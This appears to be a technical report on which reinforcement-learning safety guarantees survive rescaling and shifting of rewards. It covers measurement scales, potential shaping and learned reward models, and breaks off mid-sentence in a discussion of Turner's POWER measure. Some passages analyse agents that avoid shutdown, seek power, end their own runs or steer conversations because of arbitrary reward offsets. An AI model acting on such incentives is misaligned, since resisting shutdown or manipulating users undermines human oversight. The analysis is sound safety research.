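# Which safety guarantees survive rescaling and shifting of the reward function

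## Why a reward function has no fixed zero or unit

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a numerical signal called the reward. The designer chooses the reward function, which assigns a reward to each situation and action. A walking robot's reward may be proportional to the distance it covers, while a chess program's may be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

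Researchers often state guarantees about such a system in terms of its total reward, for example that it will reach at least 90% of the best possible total, or that its total will never fall below 50. An engineering tolerance keeps its meaning when converted from millimetres to inches, but reward numbers are less firmly defined. In most of the theory they represent preferences, which have no fixed zero or unit.

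### States, policies and returns

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each time step, the environment is in some state, the system takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state and produces a reward. The probabilities of the new state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A policy, written π, specifies the probability of taking each available action in each state.

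A single run of the process yields a sequence of rewards R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. The return of the run is their discounted sum,

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

where the discount γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its face value and a reward two steps away for 81%. Discounting keeps the sum finite even if the process never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9.

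The environment is random, and often the policy is too, so the same policy can produce different runs with different returns. J(π) is the expected return under policy π, the average over all possible runs, weighted by their probabilities. "The return of a policy" is shorthand for J(π), and the best policy is the one with the highest J(π).

### What choices between gambles can fix

A policy is in effect a gamble whose outcomes are whole runs. So asking what J(π) measures is a case of the older question of what sort of numbers can represent a preference between gambles.

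Ordinalist economists held that utility only ranks outcomes and has no numerical magnitude. If so, maximising expected utility makes no sense, because nobody can take a probability-weighted average of ranks. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* recounts, Frank Ramsey pointed out in 1926 that an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than a ranking. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

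Their theorem starts from four conditions on preferences between lotteries:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent who likes L at least as much as M, and M at least as much as N, likes L at least as much as N.
- Continuity: if M lies between L and N in preference, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes which of the two the agent prefers.

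If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected value of u.

To build u for a finite list of outcomes, one assigns 0 to the worst and 1 to the best. For any other outcome x, u(x) is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. The agent's preferences determine every p, but the builder chose 0 and 1 and could have used 32 and 212 instead.

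Nothing else is free. Let v be any other function whose expected values represent the same preferences. Since x is exactly as good as the gamble with probability p = u(x),

v(x) = p·v(best) + (1 − p)·v(worst) = [v(best) − v(worst)]·u(x) + v(worst).

So v = au + b, where a is the positive gap v(best) − v(worst) and b is v(worst). Replacing a number x with ax + b, where a > 0, is called a positive affine transformation; a is the rescaling and b is the shift. This result is the theorem's uniqueness clause, which the textbook *Game Theory* (2013) states in the standard form: preferences determine the utility function up to a positive affine transformation.

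The converse takes two lines. For any lotteries L and M,

E[au + b] = a·E[u] + b,

so a·E[u(L)] + b > a·E[u(M)] + b exactly when E[u(L)] > E[u(M)], because a is positive.

A lemma in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends this to reinforcement learning. If one reward function's expected returns are a positive linear transformation of another's, the two reward functions rank all probability distributions over runs the same way.

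Choices under risk determine more about a utility function than how it ranks outcomes, because order-preserving changes other than positive rescaling and shifting can reverse preferences between gambles. If three outcomes have utilities 0, 4 and 10, an even gamble between the first and the last has expected utility 5, so the agent prefers it to the middle outcome. Taking square roots keeps the outcomes in the same order, at 0, 2 and about 3.16, but the gamble's expected utility becomes about 1.58, so the agent now prefers the middle outcome.

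Reinforcement learning adds the assumption that the utility of a run is a discounted sum of step-by-step rewards, which the four conditions alone do not imply. The result applies only to rewards that represent preferences and nothing more. A reward that counts something, such as injuries, has a natural zero, and a designer may use that zero if the guarantee is about injuries.

### Temperature, and what a number can mean

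Psychologists ran into the same difficulty when they tried to measure sensation. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science set up a committee to decide whether this was possible. After seven years its members still disagreed, mainly about what "measurement" meant. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) proposed sorting scales by what one can do to all the numbers and still have them serve every purpose they served before. The loosest scales use numbers only as labels, like those on football shirts. The following three matter for rewards.

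| Scale | Changes that lose nothing | Example | A comparison that holds on every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | hardness of minerals | this one is harder than that one |
| Interval | x becomes ax + b, with a > 0 | temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit | this gap is twice that gap |
| Ratio | x becomes ax, with a > 0 | length, mass | this is twice that |

Temperature shows the difference between the last two rows. Ten, twenty and forty degrees Celsius are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. Twenty is twice ten, but 68 is only 1.36 times 50, so "twice as hot" reflects the thermometer's markings, not the weather. However, the gap between the second and third temperatures is twice the gap between the first and second on both scales (20 degrees against 10 in Celsius, 36 against 18 in Fahrenheit). Stevens gave calendar dates as a parallel case, since one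 period of time can be twice as long as another but no date is twice another date.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, list the utility of decision theory among the interval scales, alongside temperature and dates. They also use the term "admissible transformation" for a change that leaves what the numbers represent as it was. For a reward that represents preferences over risky outcomes, the admissible transformations of J(π) are therefore the positive affine ones. (Within one particular environment, some further changes to the individual rewards also leave the ranking of policies alone.)

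*Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic* (Suppes, 1959) holds that a numerical statement has empirical meaning only if its truth does not change under the appropriate transformations. For example, the claim that the sun's mass is greater than 10⁶ can't be judged without a unit, but the claim that the sun has at least ten times the mass of the earth can. This section uses the later formulation by Roberts, quoted in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again*, that a statement is meaningful if its truth does not change under any admissible transformation of any scale in it.

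Suppes and Zinnes illustrate the test with sentences about weight and temperature. "Stendhal weighed 150 on September 2, 1839" fails because the unit could be pounds or kilograms. The claim that the ratio of Stendhal's weight to Jane Austen's was 1.42 passes. The claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's fails, but a claim about the ratio between two temperature differences passes. The passing sentences assume that both numbers come from the same scale. For rewards, this means that a change to the reward function applies to every policy with the same a and the same b.

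A claim that is "meaningless" in this technical sense can still become true or false once someone specifies the scale. The sentence about Stendhal needs only the word "pounds". Likewise, "this policy reaches 90% of the optimum" is true or false once someone writes down the reward function's numerical values. But whether it is true then depends on which values that person chose, and someone with identical preferences could have chosen different ones.

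*Measured Inference* surveys a long dispute over how much the test forbids. Some methodologists want to ban calculations that do not suit the scale type. An intermediate position, which the paper credits to Marcus-Roberts and Roberts, allows any calculation and requires only that the hypothesis finally tested be meaningful. Stevens had already partly accepted this view, conceding that "illegal" averages of ordinal data often lead to fruitful results. The intermediate position is the sensible one for rewards. Researchers can keep computing ratios of returns, but readers need to be careful about what they conclude from them.

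Suppes found that true and meaningful premises can have a logical consequence that is not meaningful. A guarantee can therefore fail the test even when the assumptions behind its proof pass it, so anyone who relies on the guarantee has to test the final statement separately.

### A constant added at every step

Designers write rewards step by step, while guarantees usually concern the return, so it helps to know how a change to the one shows up in the other. Suppose the designer replaces each reward R by R' = aR + b in a process that never ends. The new return of a run is

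(aR₀ + b) + γ(aR₁ + b) + γ²(aR₂ + b) + …
= a(R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …) + b(1 + γ + γ² + …).

The second bracket is 1/(1 − γ). Taking expected values gives

J' = aJ + b/(1 − γ).

In a process that never ends, multiplying every reward by the same positive number and adding the same constant rescales and shifts every policy's return equally, so the ranking of policies stays the same. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) proves that adding (1 − γ)c to every reward raises the expected return from every state by exactly c and leaves every comparison between actions unchanged. If runs can stop at different times, adding a constant to each step's reward also rewards or penalizes longer runs, which can change the ranking.

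In a standard teaching example, a marker moves at random on a five-by-five grid. Bumping into the edge gives a reward of −1, leaving one special square gives 10, leaving another gives 5, and every other move gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is 8.8 from the best starting square and −2.0 from the worst. Adding 1 to every reward raises each expected return by 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, to 18.8 for the best square and 8.0 for the worst. A designer might have described the worst square as a losing position under the original rewards, but now no reward or expected return is negative, even though the marker's situation hasn't changed.

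Adding 1 to each reward raises every return by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 at γ = 0.99 and grows quickly as γ approaches 1. Engineers often shift rewards by subtracting the average reward, because many learning algorithms then learn faster. Two teams with the same task and the same preferences can therefore report returns that are hundreds of points apart.

### Four policies

This report uses one example from here on, a never-ending task with γ = 0.9 and four policies. The best possible policy has a return of 100, a candidate proposed for deployment has 90, the policy now in use has 60, and the worst possible policy has 0. The table gives these returns and the returns after each of two reward shifts, along with each return's percentage of the best return in its column.

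| Policy | Original return | After adding 900 | After subtracting 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 100 (100%) | 1,000 (100%) | 20 (100%) |
| Candidate | 90 (90%) | 990 (99%) | 10 (50%) |
| Present practice | 60 (60%) | 960 (96%) | −20 (−100%) |
| Worst | 0 (0%) | 900 (90%) | −80 (−400%) |

Adding 90 to the reward at every step gives the middle column, and subtracting 8 at every step gives the last column, according to the formula for a shift.

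In all three columns, the policies take the same actions with the same probabilities and lead to the same events. The preferred option is also the same in every choice, including risky ones. One such choice is between the candidate for certain and a coin toss between the best policy and present practice. The candidate is worth 90 and the coin toss 80 in the first column, 990 and 980 in the second, and 10 and 0 in the third, so the candidate is better by 10 each time.

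Yet the candidate achieves 90%, 99% or 50% of the best return, depending on the column. Suppose a safety rule admits any policy that achieves at least 90% of the best return. With the original numbers, it admits the best policy and the candidate but rejects present practice. After the shift of +900, it admits all four policies, including the worst possible one. After the shift of −80, it admits only the best. The preferences don't determine which set of numbers to use, so someone who wrote the rule in good faith and checked it correctly could have reached any of these three verdicts.

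## Which changes to a reward leave the task the same

Adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change which policy is best in a process that never ends, but it can in tasks that end, as many do. Other changes alter each reward by a different amount and still leave the ranking of policies the same. So before testing whether a guarantee is invariant, one has to work out which changes to the reward leave the task the same in that setting.

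### Tasks that can end

An agent in a corridor is five steps away from a reward of 3, and collecting it ends the run. The agent can also stop immediately for a return of 0, or wander for any length of time. Rewards are not discounted. The table shows what happens when the designer adds an extra reward to every step.

| Extra reward per step | Stop now | Walk straight there | Wander 100 steps, then walk | Best choice |
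|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | collect the reward |
| −1 | 0 | −2 | −102 | stop now |
| +1 | 0 | 8 | 108 | never finish |

With a step reward of −1, the five-step walk earns −5 for the steps and 3 for finishing, a total of −2, so the agent stays put. With a step reward of +1, a longer detour always earns more than a shorter one. The agent stays put once the step reward falls below −0.6 and delays finishing once it rises above 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, these thresholds move to about −0.48 and +0.33. Discounting therefore widens the range of step rewards for which the agent finishes by the shortest route, but a step reward outside that range still changes its behavior.

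Adding a constant b to each reward in a run of n steps adds bn to the undiscounted return and b(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) to the discounted return. Both amounts depend on n, which the agent can influence, so the shift can change how policies rank. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a terminal state as one that leads only to itself, with reward 0, which makes a finished run an infinite run whose remaining rewards are all 0. With discounting, adding b to those zeros too would preserve the ranking. But a program normally stops issuing rewards when the run stops, so those zeros are not shifted.

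The return still has no natural zero in such a task. A designer could add 10 to the reward for any first choice, including the choice to stop, and every return would rise by 10. But the designer can't add a constant to the reward at every step without changing the task.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn rewards or imitate behaviour, includes a task where adding a constant to the reward reverses the best policy. The agent can alternate between two states until time runs out, or move to a third state that ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in one version and −1 in the other, a difference of 2. The best policy is to keep alternating in the first version and to end the episode as soon as possible in the second. The task tests for a known bug in many imitation-learning programs, which wrongly assign a value of zero to terminal states. Because of this bug,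 the sign of the learned reward biases the agent towards ending the episode early or prolonging it. The algorithm looks better than it is when that bias happens to suit the task.

The problem also arises without a bug. In *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019), a simulated pendulum incurs costs as it moves, and the episode ends early if it strays too far. This creates a false optimum in which the controller ends the episode early to stop accumulating costs. Many benchmark tasks include an "alive bonus", a positive reward for each step survived. This bonus is a per-step shift, and designers use it because it changes what the agent does.

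Algorithm designers who want invariance to shifts have to exclude termination explicitly. In *An Augmented Lagrangian Approach to Lifted Bellman Linear Programming*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a policy from a fixed dataset using estimates of Q, the expected return after a given action, and V, the expected return from a given state. They divide the term that improves the policy by the average size of Q − V. With termination excluded, changing every reward r to cr + b, with c positive, multiplies Q and V by c and then adds b/(1 − γ) to each. The added constant cancels in the subtraction and c cancels in the division, so the policy update stays the same. An older method divides by the average size of Q alone, and its update is reliably unchanged only when b = 0.

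The proof assumes a continuing task in which no state has a fixed value. Park and colleagues note that with true terminal states a reward shift changes the best policy, so invariance would be undesirable there. The assumption can also fail by accident if the dataset contains transitions into a state but none out of it. Their basic formulation gives that state a value of zero, so it acts as a terminal state even though the real task continues.

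### Reward ranges and an agent's own death

Shifting the reward can change the behaviour of AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment and maximizes expected reward. AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that a reward-maximizing agent treats death exactly like a permanent state with reward 0, even though no one specified that reward.

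The paper then considers a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative, and at least one action has a positive value, the agent avoids every action that leads to certain immediate death. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever there is one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, subtracting 1 from all of them therefore changes death from the worst possible outcome to the best. The designer can prevent this by adding an explicit death state and shifting its reward along with the rest.

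An agent that must learn about its environment behaves less predictably. It can never observe its own death, so each risky step it survives makes it more confident that the environment is safe. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimated chance of dying on the path it actually follows tends to zero, however dangerous the environment is. AIXI may still expect to die from actions it has never tried, such as stepping off a cliff. The range of the rewards would then matter only for the dangers the agent still believes in.

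Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using a negative reward range as a safety device, since an agent that became capable enough to destroy itself would do so before it became more dangerous. They concede that such an agent would itself be a hazard. AIXI is also uncomputable, and they warn that practical agents may behave differently. The corridor example does not depend on AIXI, but there too, a guarantee that an agent will not resist being switched off can be true under one reward function and false under another that differs from it by a constant.

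### Potential shaping

In tasks that never end, the constant shift belongs to a much larger family of harmless changes, which researchers found while trying to speed up learning. If the real reward comes only at the goal, an agent may take a very long time to find it, so designers add smaller rewards along the way. These can backfire. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. It learned to ride in a loop and collect the progress reward repeatedly.

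Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer picks a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state a number, such as minus its distance from the goal. The reward for moving from state s to state s' becomes

R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

Over n steps, the added terms come to

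[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)]
= γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, and so on down the line. Only the two ends survive. If the process never ends and Φ is bounded, γⁿΦ(sₙ) shrinks to nothing and −Φ(s₀) is left. The policy has no influence over the starting state, so every policy's expected return moves by the same amount:

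J' = J − E[Φ(s₀)].

Riding in a loop therefore earns no more from the shaping terms than riding to the goal.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the per-step shift is a special case of potential shaping. If Φ equals −b/(1 − γ) in every state, then γΦ − Φ = b, so shaping adds b to the reward at every step.

If episodes can end, the leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) no longer vanishes, and it depends on where the episode ends. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that this happens even in tasks with no natural end, because engineers often split training into finite episodes. The standard fix, from Grześ (2017), is to set the potential to zero in every state where an episode stops, but the shaping then gives the agent no lasting incentive to explore. *Exploiting Multiple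 Abstractions* therefore gives up the guarantee of an identical policy while the agent explores, and recovers convergence to the best policy by other means.

The same repair can also add a harmless per-step bonus to a task that ends. To add 1 at each step with γ = 0.9, the designer sets Φ to −10 in every ordinary state and 0 at the end. Each ordinary step then gains 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, and the final step gains 0 + 10 = 10. This final bonus equals the discounted total the agent would have collected in bonuses by continuing forever, so the bonuses give it no reason to delay.

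Ng and colleagues also proved that any change to the rewards other than potential shaping and positive rescaling can make the agent settle on a worse policy in some environment. A designer who does not know how the environment behaves can therefore safely make only these two kinds of change.

*On Reward-Balancing Methods for Reinforcement Learning* (Baroncini, Gharesifard and Notarstefano, 2026) studies algorithms that use this freedom to adjust the reward repeatedly until the best policy is to take the action with the highest immediate reward. One potential that achieves this is the best attainable expected return from each state. Every best action then has an expected reward of 0, and every other action has a negative one. The task is the same, but the best policy's return is now 0, whatever it was originally.

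### Moving reward between possible next states

More changes leave the task the same if the environment's transition probabilities are fixed. Suppose an action leads to state A or state B with equal probability, and the reward is 10 for arriving in A and 0 for arriving in B. The expected reward is 5. It would still be 5 if the designer set the reward to 5 for both states, or to 1,000 for A and −990 for B. Skalse and Abate use the term S'-redistribution for any change that moves reward between the possible next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state. S'-redistribution also allows any change to the rewards for transitions that never happen.

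Redistribution leaves J(π) unchanged for every policy but changes the returns of individual runs. Under the second scheme, a single step can carry a penalty of 990. A guarantee about expected return still holds after redistribution, but a guarantee that no runs, or only a few, fall below some level may not.

The redistribution also preserves the task only if the probabilities stay the same. If A becomes 60% likely, the original rewards give an expected 6 and the redistributed ones give 204. If A instead gave −990 and B gave 1,000, the expected reward would be −194. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved that wherever the transition probabilities differ between training and deployment, a redistribution with no effect in training can produce any expected rewards in deployment. Potential shaping,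 by contrast, works for any transition probabilities, but the designer has to use the same discount as the agent.

### When two rewards order all policies alike

Skalse and Abate prove that, in a given environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if some combination of potential shaping, successor redistribution and positive rescaling turns one into the other. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount strictly between 0 and 1, and no unreachable states.

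One direction follows from how each change affects J. Rescaling multiplies J by the same positive number for every policy, shaping subtracts the same constant from J for every policy, and redistribution leaves J unchanged.

The other direction resembles the construction of a utility function from gambles. J(π) is a sum over transitions, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy makes that transition, counting later visits at a discount. Take the four policies with returns of 100, 90, 60 and 0. There is a policy whose transition frequencies are nine parts the best policy's and one part the worst's. Its return is 90, so it ties with the candidate. Any reward function that orders all policies alike must preserve this tie, which forces

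J'(candidate) = 0.9·J'(best) + 0.1·J'(worst).

The same argument applies to every policy, so we must have J' = aJ + b with a > 0. The only reward changes that shift all returns by the same constant are shaping and redistribution, so the list is complete.

This theorem means that any change to the individual rewards that keeps the order of all policies only rescales their expected returns J by one factor and shifts them by one constant. A guarantee written in terms of J can therefore be tested against those two changes alone. Skalse and Abate also use the theorem to define distances between reward functions that are zero exactly when the functions order all policies the same way.

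A designer can change the reward in more ways if only the set of best policies has to stay the same, rather than the full order of policies. The designer can choose any new value for each state and set the rewards so that the best actions attain it and all other actions fall short by any amount, whether 0.01 or 1,000. A policy that was nearly as good as the best can therefore become very bad, and a very bad one can become nearly as good as the best, so this weaker standard can't support guarantees about policies that are only close to the best. Skalse and colleagues add a practical reason to preserve the full order, which is that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy.

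Fewer changes leave the task the same if the reward has to represent preferences between all gambles over whole runs, including gambles that no policy in the environment could produce. Redistribution is then ruled out. Skalse and colleagues prove that the only changes still allowed are positive rescaling, potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and changes to transitions that no run can reach.

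### Rewards learned from comparisons

Often nobody can write down a suitable reward function, so developers fit one to people's choices. With a language model, a program that writes a response to a prompt, a person typically sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then train a reward model, a second program that gives each response a score, to predict these choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model:

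P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[r(A) − r(B)])),

where r is the score and β measures how reliably people choose the response with the higher score. At β = 0 they toss a coin. As β grows, they almost never choose the lower-scoring one.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. If we add a number f(x) to the score of every response to prompt x, it cancels out, and this number can be different for each prompt. Suppose two poems written for one prompt score 2 and 1, while two answers to a medical question score 7 and 6. With β = 1, the model predicts that people choose the better response 73% of the time in both cases. If the medical answers scored −3 and −4 instead, every prediction would be the same, so we couldn't distinguish the two versions with any amount of data. But a rule that releases only responses scoring at least 5 would release the better medical answer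 if it scored 7 and block it if it scored −3.

Adding a function of the prompt, f(x), to the reward does no harm when the scores are used only to train a model on prompts it can't influence. It changes every policy's return by the same amount, the average of f(x), just as shaping changes every return by a constant when the potential varies between starting states. In a long conversation, though, the model's earlier replies affect what the user writes next, so if developers add up scores from successive turns, an arbitrary f(x) can reward the model for steering the conversation towards certain prompts.

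The unit of a learned reward is nearly as arbitrary as its zero. Doubling all the scores and halving β, the factor that multiplies score gaps in the choice model, leaves every predicted choice unchanged. Setting β = 1 defines the unit as the gap at which people choose the better response 73% of the time, so the unit depends on how consistent people are. If they are less consistent on hard prompts than on easy ones, a gap of 1 may not represent the same difference in quality on both. When developers combine several learned rewards, each one brings its own arbitrary unit and zero.

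Skalse and colleagues consider people who compare any two fragments of behaviour, even a single step against an empty fragment. An empty fragment has a return of 0, so this comparison measures the step's reward relative to zero. With β known and unlimited data, the choice frequencies then determine the reward for every possible transition. Comparisons between whole runs, however, cannot rule out potential shaping with the same potential in every starting state.

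Under the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of mistakes in people's choices shows how far apart two options are. If people never made mistakes, their choices would show only which option is better, and any increasing transformation of the scores would fit those choices equally well, even one that reverses preferences between gambles. Skalse and colleagues conclude that error-free comparisons are not enough to find the best policy when the environment is random. They also stress that the extra information in noisy choices depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula exactly, and real people's mistakes may not.

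Comparison data can also leave undetermined whether an agent will seek or avoid termination. If people compare clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward at each step changes both undiscounted sums by the same amount, so the difference between them stays the same. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that such a constant has no effect on how well the learned function fits the data, but can decide whether ending an episode is desirable when tasks vary in length. One remedy is to train on runs that continue after termination with an endless series of zero rewards, which gives the learned function a fixed zero. Developers have more commonly made every task the same length, and the paper suggests that poor results on tasks of varying length may be part of the reason.

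### Admissible changes by setting

| Setting | Changes that leave the task the same |
|---|---|
| Never-ending task, environment's probabilities unknown | positive rescaling; potential shaping, which includes a constant at every step |
| Every run has the same fixed length | positive rescaling; a constant at every step; shaping with zero potential at the end |
| Runs can end at different times | positive rescaling; shaping with zero potential at the end, but no constant per step |
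| Never-ending task in one fixed environment, order of all policies matters | positive rescaling; shaping; successor redistribution |
| Never-ending task in one fixed environment, only the best policies matter | any change that keeps the same actions best in every state |
| Never-ending task, preferences between all gambles over runs matter | positive rescaling; shaping with the same potential in every starting state; changes to unreachable transitions |
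| Bradley–Terry choices within each prompt, β known | a separate shift for each prompt |
| Bradley–Terry choices within each prompt, β unknown | a separate shift for each prompt; one positive rescaling of all scores |
| Only rankings of outcomes matter | any increasing transformation of the scores |

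## Why an invariant guarantee must compare at least three returns

In a fixed environment, any reward change that keeps the order of all policies turns each policy's expected return J into aJ + B, where a is positive and both a and B are the same for every policy. A guarantee about returns is invariant if no choice of a and B changes whether it holds. A short proof shows which few kinds of comparison are invariant.

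### One or two returns

An invariant test that depends only on one policy's return must give every policy the same result, because a shift can turn that return into any other number. For example, the test "a return of at least 50" is not invariant. A candidate policy with a return of 90 passes, but subtracting 80 from every return lowers its return to 10, so it fails.

With two returns, one comparison survives. Let J₁ be the larger and J₂ the smaller, and choose

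a = 1/(J₁ − J₂) and B = −J₂/(J₁ − J₂).

Since J₁ is larger, a is positive and the change is admissible. It sends J₁ to 1 and J₂ to 0.

Rescaling and shifting the reward can turn any two unequal returns into 1 and 0. The best policy's 100 and the candidate's 90 become 1 and 0 if we divide by 10 and subtract 9. The candidate's 90 and the worst policy's 0 become 1 and 0 if we divide by 90. An invariant test that compares only two returns must therefore give the same result for both pairs, even though the lead is 10 in one and 90 in the other. Its result can depend only on which return is larger, or on whether the two are equal.

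Measurement theorists describe this property by classifying interval scales as type (2, 2) (Hand, 1996, *Statistics and the Theory of Measurement*). An admissible change of scale can take any two values to any other two in the same order, and choosing where two values go determines the whole change. Ratio scales are type (1, 1), so two numbers are enough for a claim such as "half as many injuries", because injuries have a natural zero. Ordinal scales are type (∞, ∞), so comparing more values still shows only their order.

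An invariant guarantee can include a number and compare only two returns at a time. In "The candidate beats present practice in 95% of the test environments", for example, the 95% is the share of environments where the candidate's return is higher. A guarantee needs a third return when it states how much better one policy is than another.

### Three or more returns

Take three returns with J₂ greater than J₃, and apply the change that sends J₂ to 1 and J₃ to 0. The same change sends J₁ to

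t = (J₁ − J₃)/(J₂ − J₃).

An invariant test must give the same result for J₁, J₂, J₃ as for t, 1, 0, where t = (J₁ − J₃)/(J₂ − J₃). Since 1 and 0 are fixed, the result can depend only on t. This ratio is itself invariant, because B cancels in each subtraction and a cancels in the division. If J₂ is smaller than J₃, we map J₂ to −1 instead of 1, since a must be positive, and the rest of the argument is unchanged. An invariant test of three returns can therefore depend only on their order and this ratio.

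Each return beyond the third adds one more ratio. Rescaling and shifting the four policies' returns so that the best is 1 and the worst is 0 puts the candidate at 0.9 and present practice at 0.6. Adding 900 to the original returns, or subtracting 80 from them, leaves these two numbers unchanged. Every invariant fact about the sizes of the four returns follows from them.

Mackey and Katsevich (2014), in *STATS 300A Lecture 18*, reach the same ratios in two stages. They subtract one value from all the others, which removes the shift, and then divide by one of the differences, which removes the unit. (They also allow a to be negative, so their version doesn't preserve the order of the returns.) They show that the stages don't work in reverse. If we divide first, a return of 90 against a best of 100 gives 0.9, and so does a return of 9 against a best of 10. Adding 10 to every return changes the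 ratios to 100/110, or about 0.91, and 19/20, or 0.95. Knowing the original 0.9 and the exact shift is therefore not enough to work out the new ratio.

Many guarantees are inequalities between weighted sums of returns, and these have a quick test. Move every term to one side and add up the coefficients. If they add up to zero, B cancels and the inequality is invariant. If they don't, a large enough shift in one direction or the other reverses it. "The candidate reaches at least 90% of the best return" amounts to

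J(candidate) − 0.9·J(best) ≥ 0.

Here the coefficients add up to 0.1, so the guarantee does not survive shifting the reward. Subtracting 0.1·J(worst) brings the sum to zero, and the guarantee then requires the candidate's return to be at least 90% of the way from the worst policy's return to the best policy's. With only two returns, coefficients that add up to zero must be equal and opposite, so the inequality can only require one return to be at least as large as the other.

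Two temperature examples from Suppes and Zinnes fit this test. It is not meaningful to claim that the maximum temperatures on two days add up to more than the maximum on a third, but it is meaningful to claim that January's average maximum exceeds February's. Both claims involve adding temperatures, but the coefficients balance only in the second, where they total 1 on each side.

Computer scientists faced the same problem when grading algorithms that find good but imperfect solutions. On a road map with n junctions, one task is to choose as few junctions as possible so that every road has a chosen junction at one or both ends. Another is to choose as many junctions as possible with no road between any two of them. The junctions left out of a solution to one task form a solution to the other, so a solution of size k becomes one of size n − k, and a sensible grade would be the same for both.

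Demange and Paschos (1996), in *On an approximation measure founded on the links between optimization and polynomial approximation theory*, showed that a grade based only on a solution's value and the optimum can't both improve whenever the solution improves and stay the same under affine changes to the objective. Ausiello and Paschos (2005) recount these requirements in *Differential approximation*. By the argument about two returns, an invariant function of those two values gives every imperfect solution the same grade. Demange and Paschos therefore added the value of the worst solution as a third quantity, which leads to the differential ratio.

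### Invariant, covariant or meaningless

The table applies five guarantees to the candidate, first with the original returns and then after two admissible changes.

| Guarantee | Original returns | After subtracting 80 | After doubling | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better than present practice | 90 against 60 | 10 against −20 | 180 against 120 | invariant |
| Closes at least 75% of the gap between present practice and the best | 30/40 | 30/40 | 60/80 | invariant |
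| Regret of at most 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 | covariant |
| Return of at least 90 | 90 | 10 | 180 | covariant |
| At least 90% of the best return | 90% | 50% | 90% | meaningless without a further convention |

Regret is the difference between two returns, so a shift doesn't change it and rescaling multiplies it by a. "Regret of at most 10" stays correct if we also multiply the limit by a, so the limit becomes 20 when the rewards double. The minimum return of 90 must be both rescaled and shifted, which makes it 90a + B.

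A covariant guarantee is sound as long as the limit is rescaled along with the reward function, but it is easy to change one without the other. Suppose an engineer divides all rewards by ten to make training more stable and forgets to rescale the safety limit, which stays at 10. The returns are now 10, 9, 6 and 0. The worst policy has a regret of exactly 10, so the limit admits all four policies.

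Suppes and Zinnes allow a constant in a statement to change when the scale changes, provided that its new value depends only on the transformation and not on the things measured. The new limits 10a and 90a + B meet this condition, but the percentage in the 90% guarantee doesn't. In the example of 90 against 100 and 9 against 10, the same shift turns 90% into 91% for one pair and 95% for the other, so no single converted percentage is right for both.

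The missing convention is which return to count as zero. The candidate achieves 90% of the possible improvement over the worst policy, but only 75% of the possible improvement over present practice. Both figures are invariant, but they support different guarantees, and the preferences alone don't determine which one a safety rule should use.

### Optimality probability and POWER

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, works out how three quantities respond to rescaling and shifting. The thesis is about what optimal policies tend to do when the reward function is drawn at random from some distribution. It proves, for example, that in a range of environments most reward functions have an optimal policy that avoids shutdown. The quantities are:

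- Optimality probability: the chance that a given course of behaviour is optimal for the reward function drawn.
- POWER: how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over the reward functions. For each one, take the best attainable expected return from the state, V*, subtract the reward R in the state itself, and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, which converts the total into an average per step.
- Attainable-utility distance: the average gap between the best attainable returns from two states, ignoring its sign and multiplied by 1 − γ.

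Turner applies the same change, aR + b, to every reward function in the distribution. Optimality probability stays the same, because each reward function keeps its optimal policies. For POWER, V* becomes aV* + b/(1 − γ) and R becomes aR + b, so the new value is the average of

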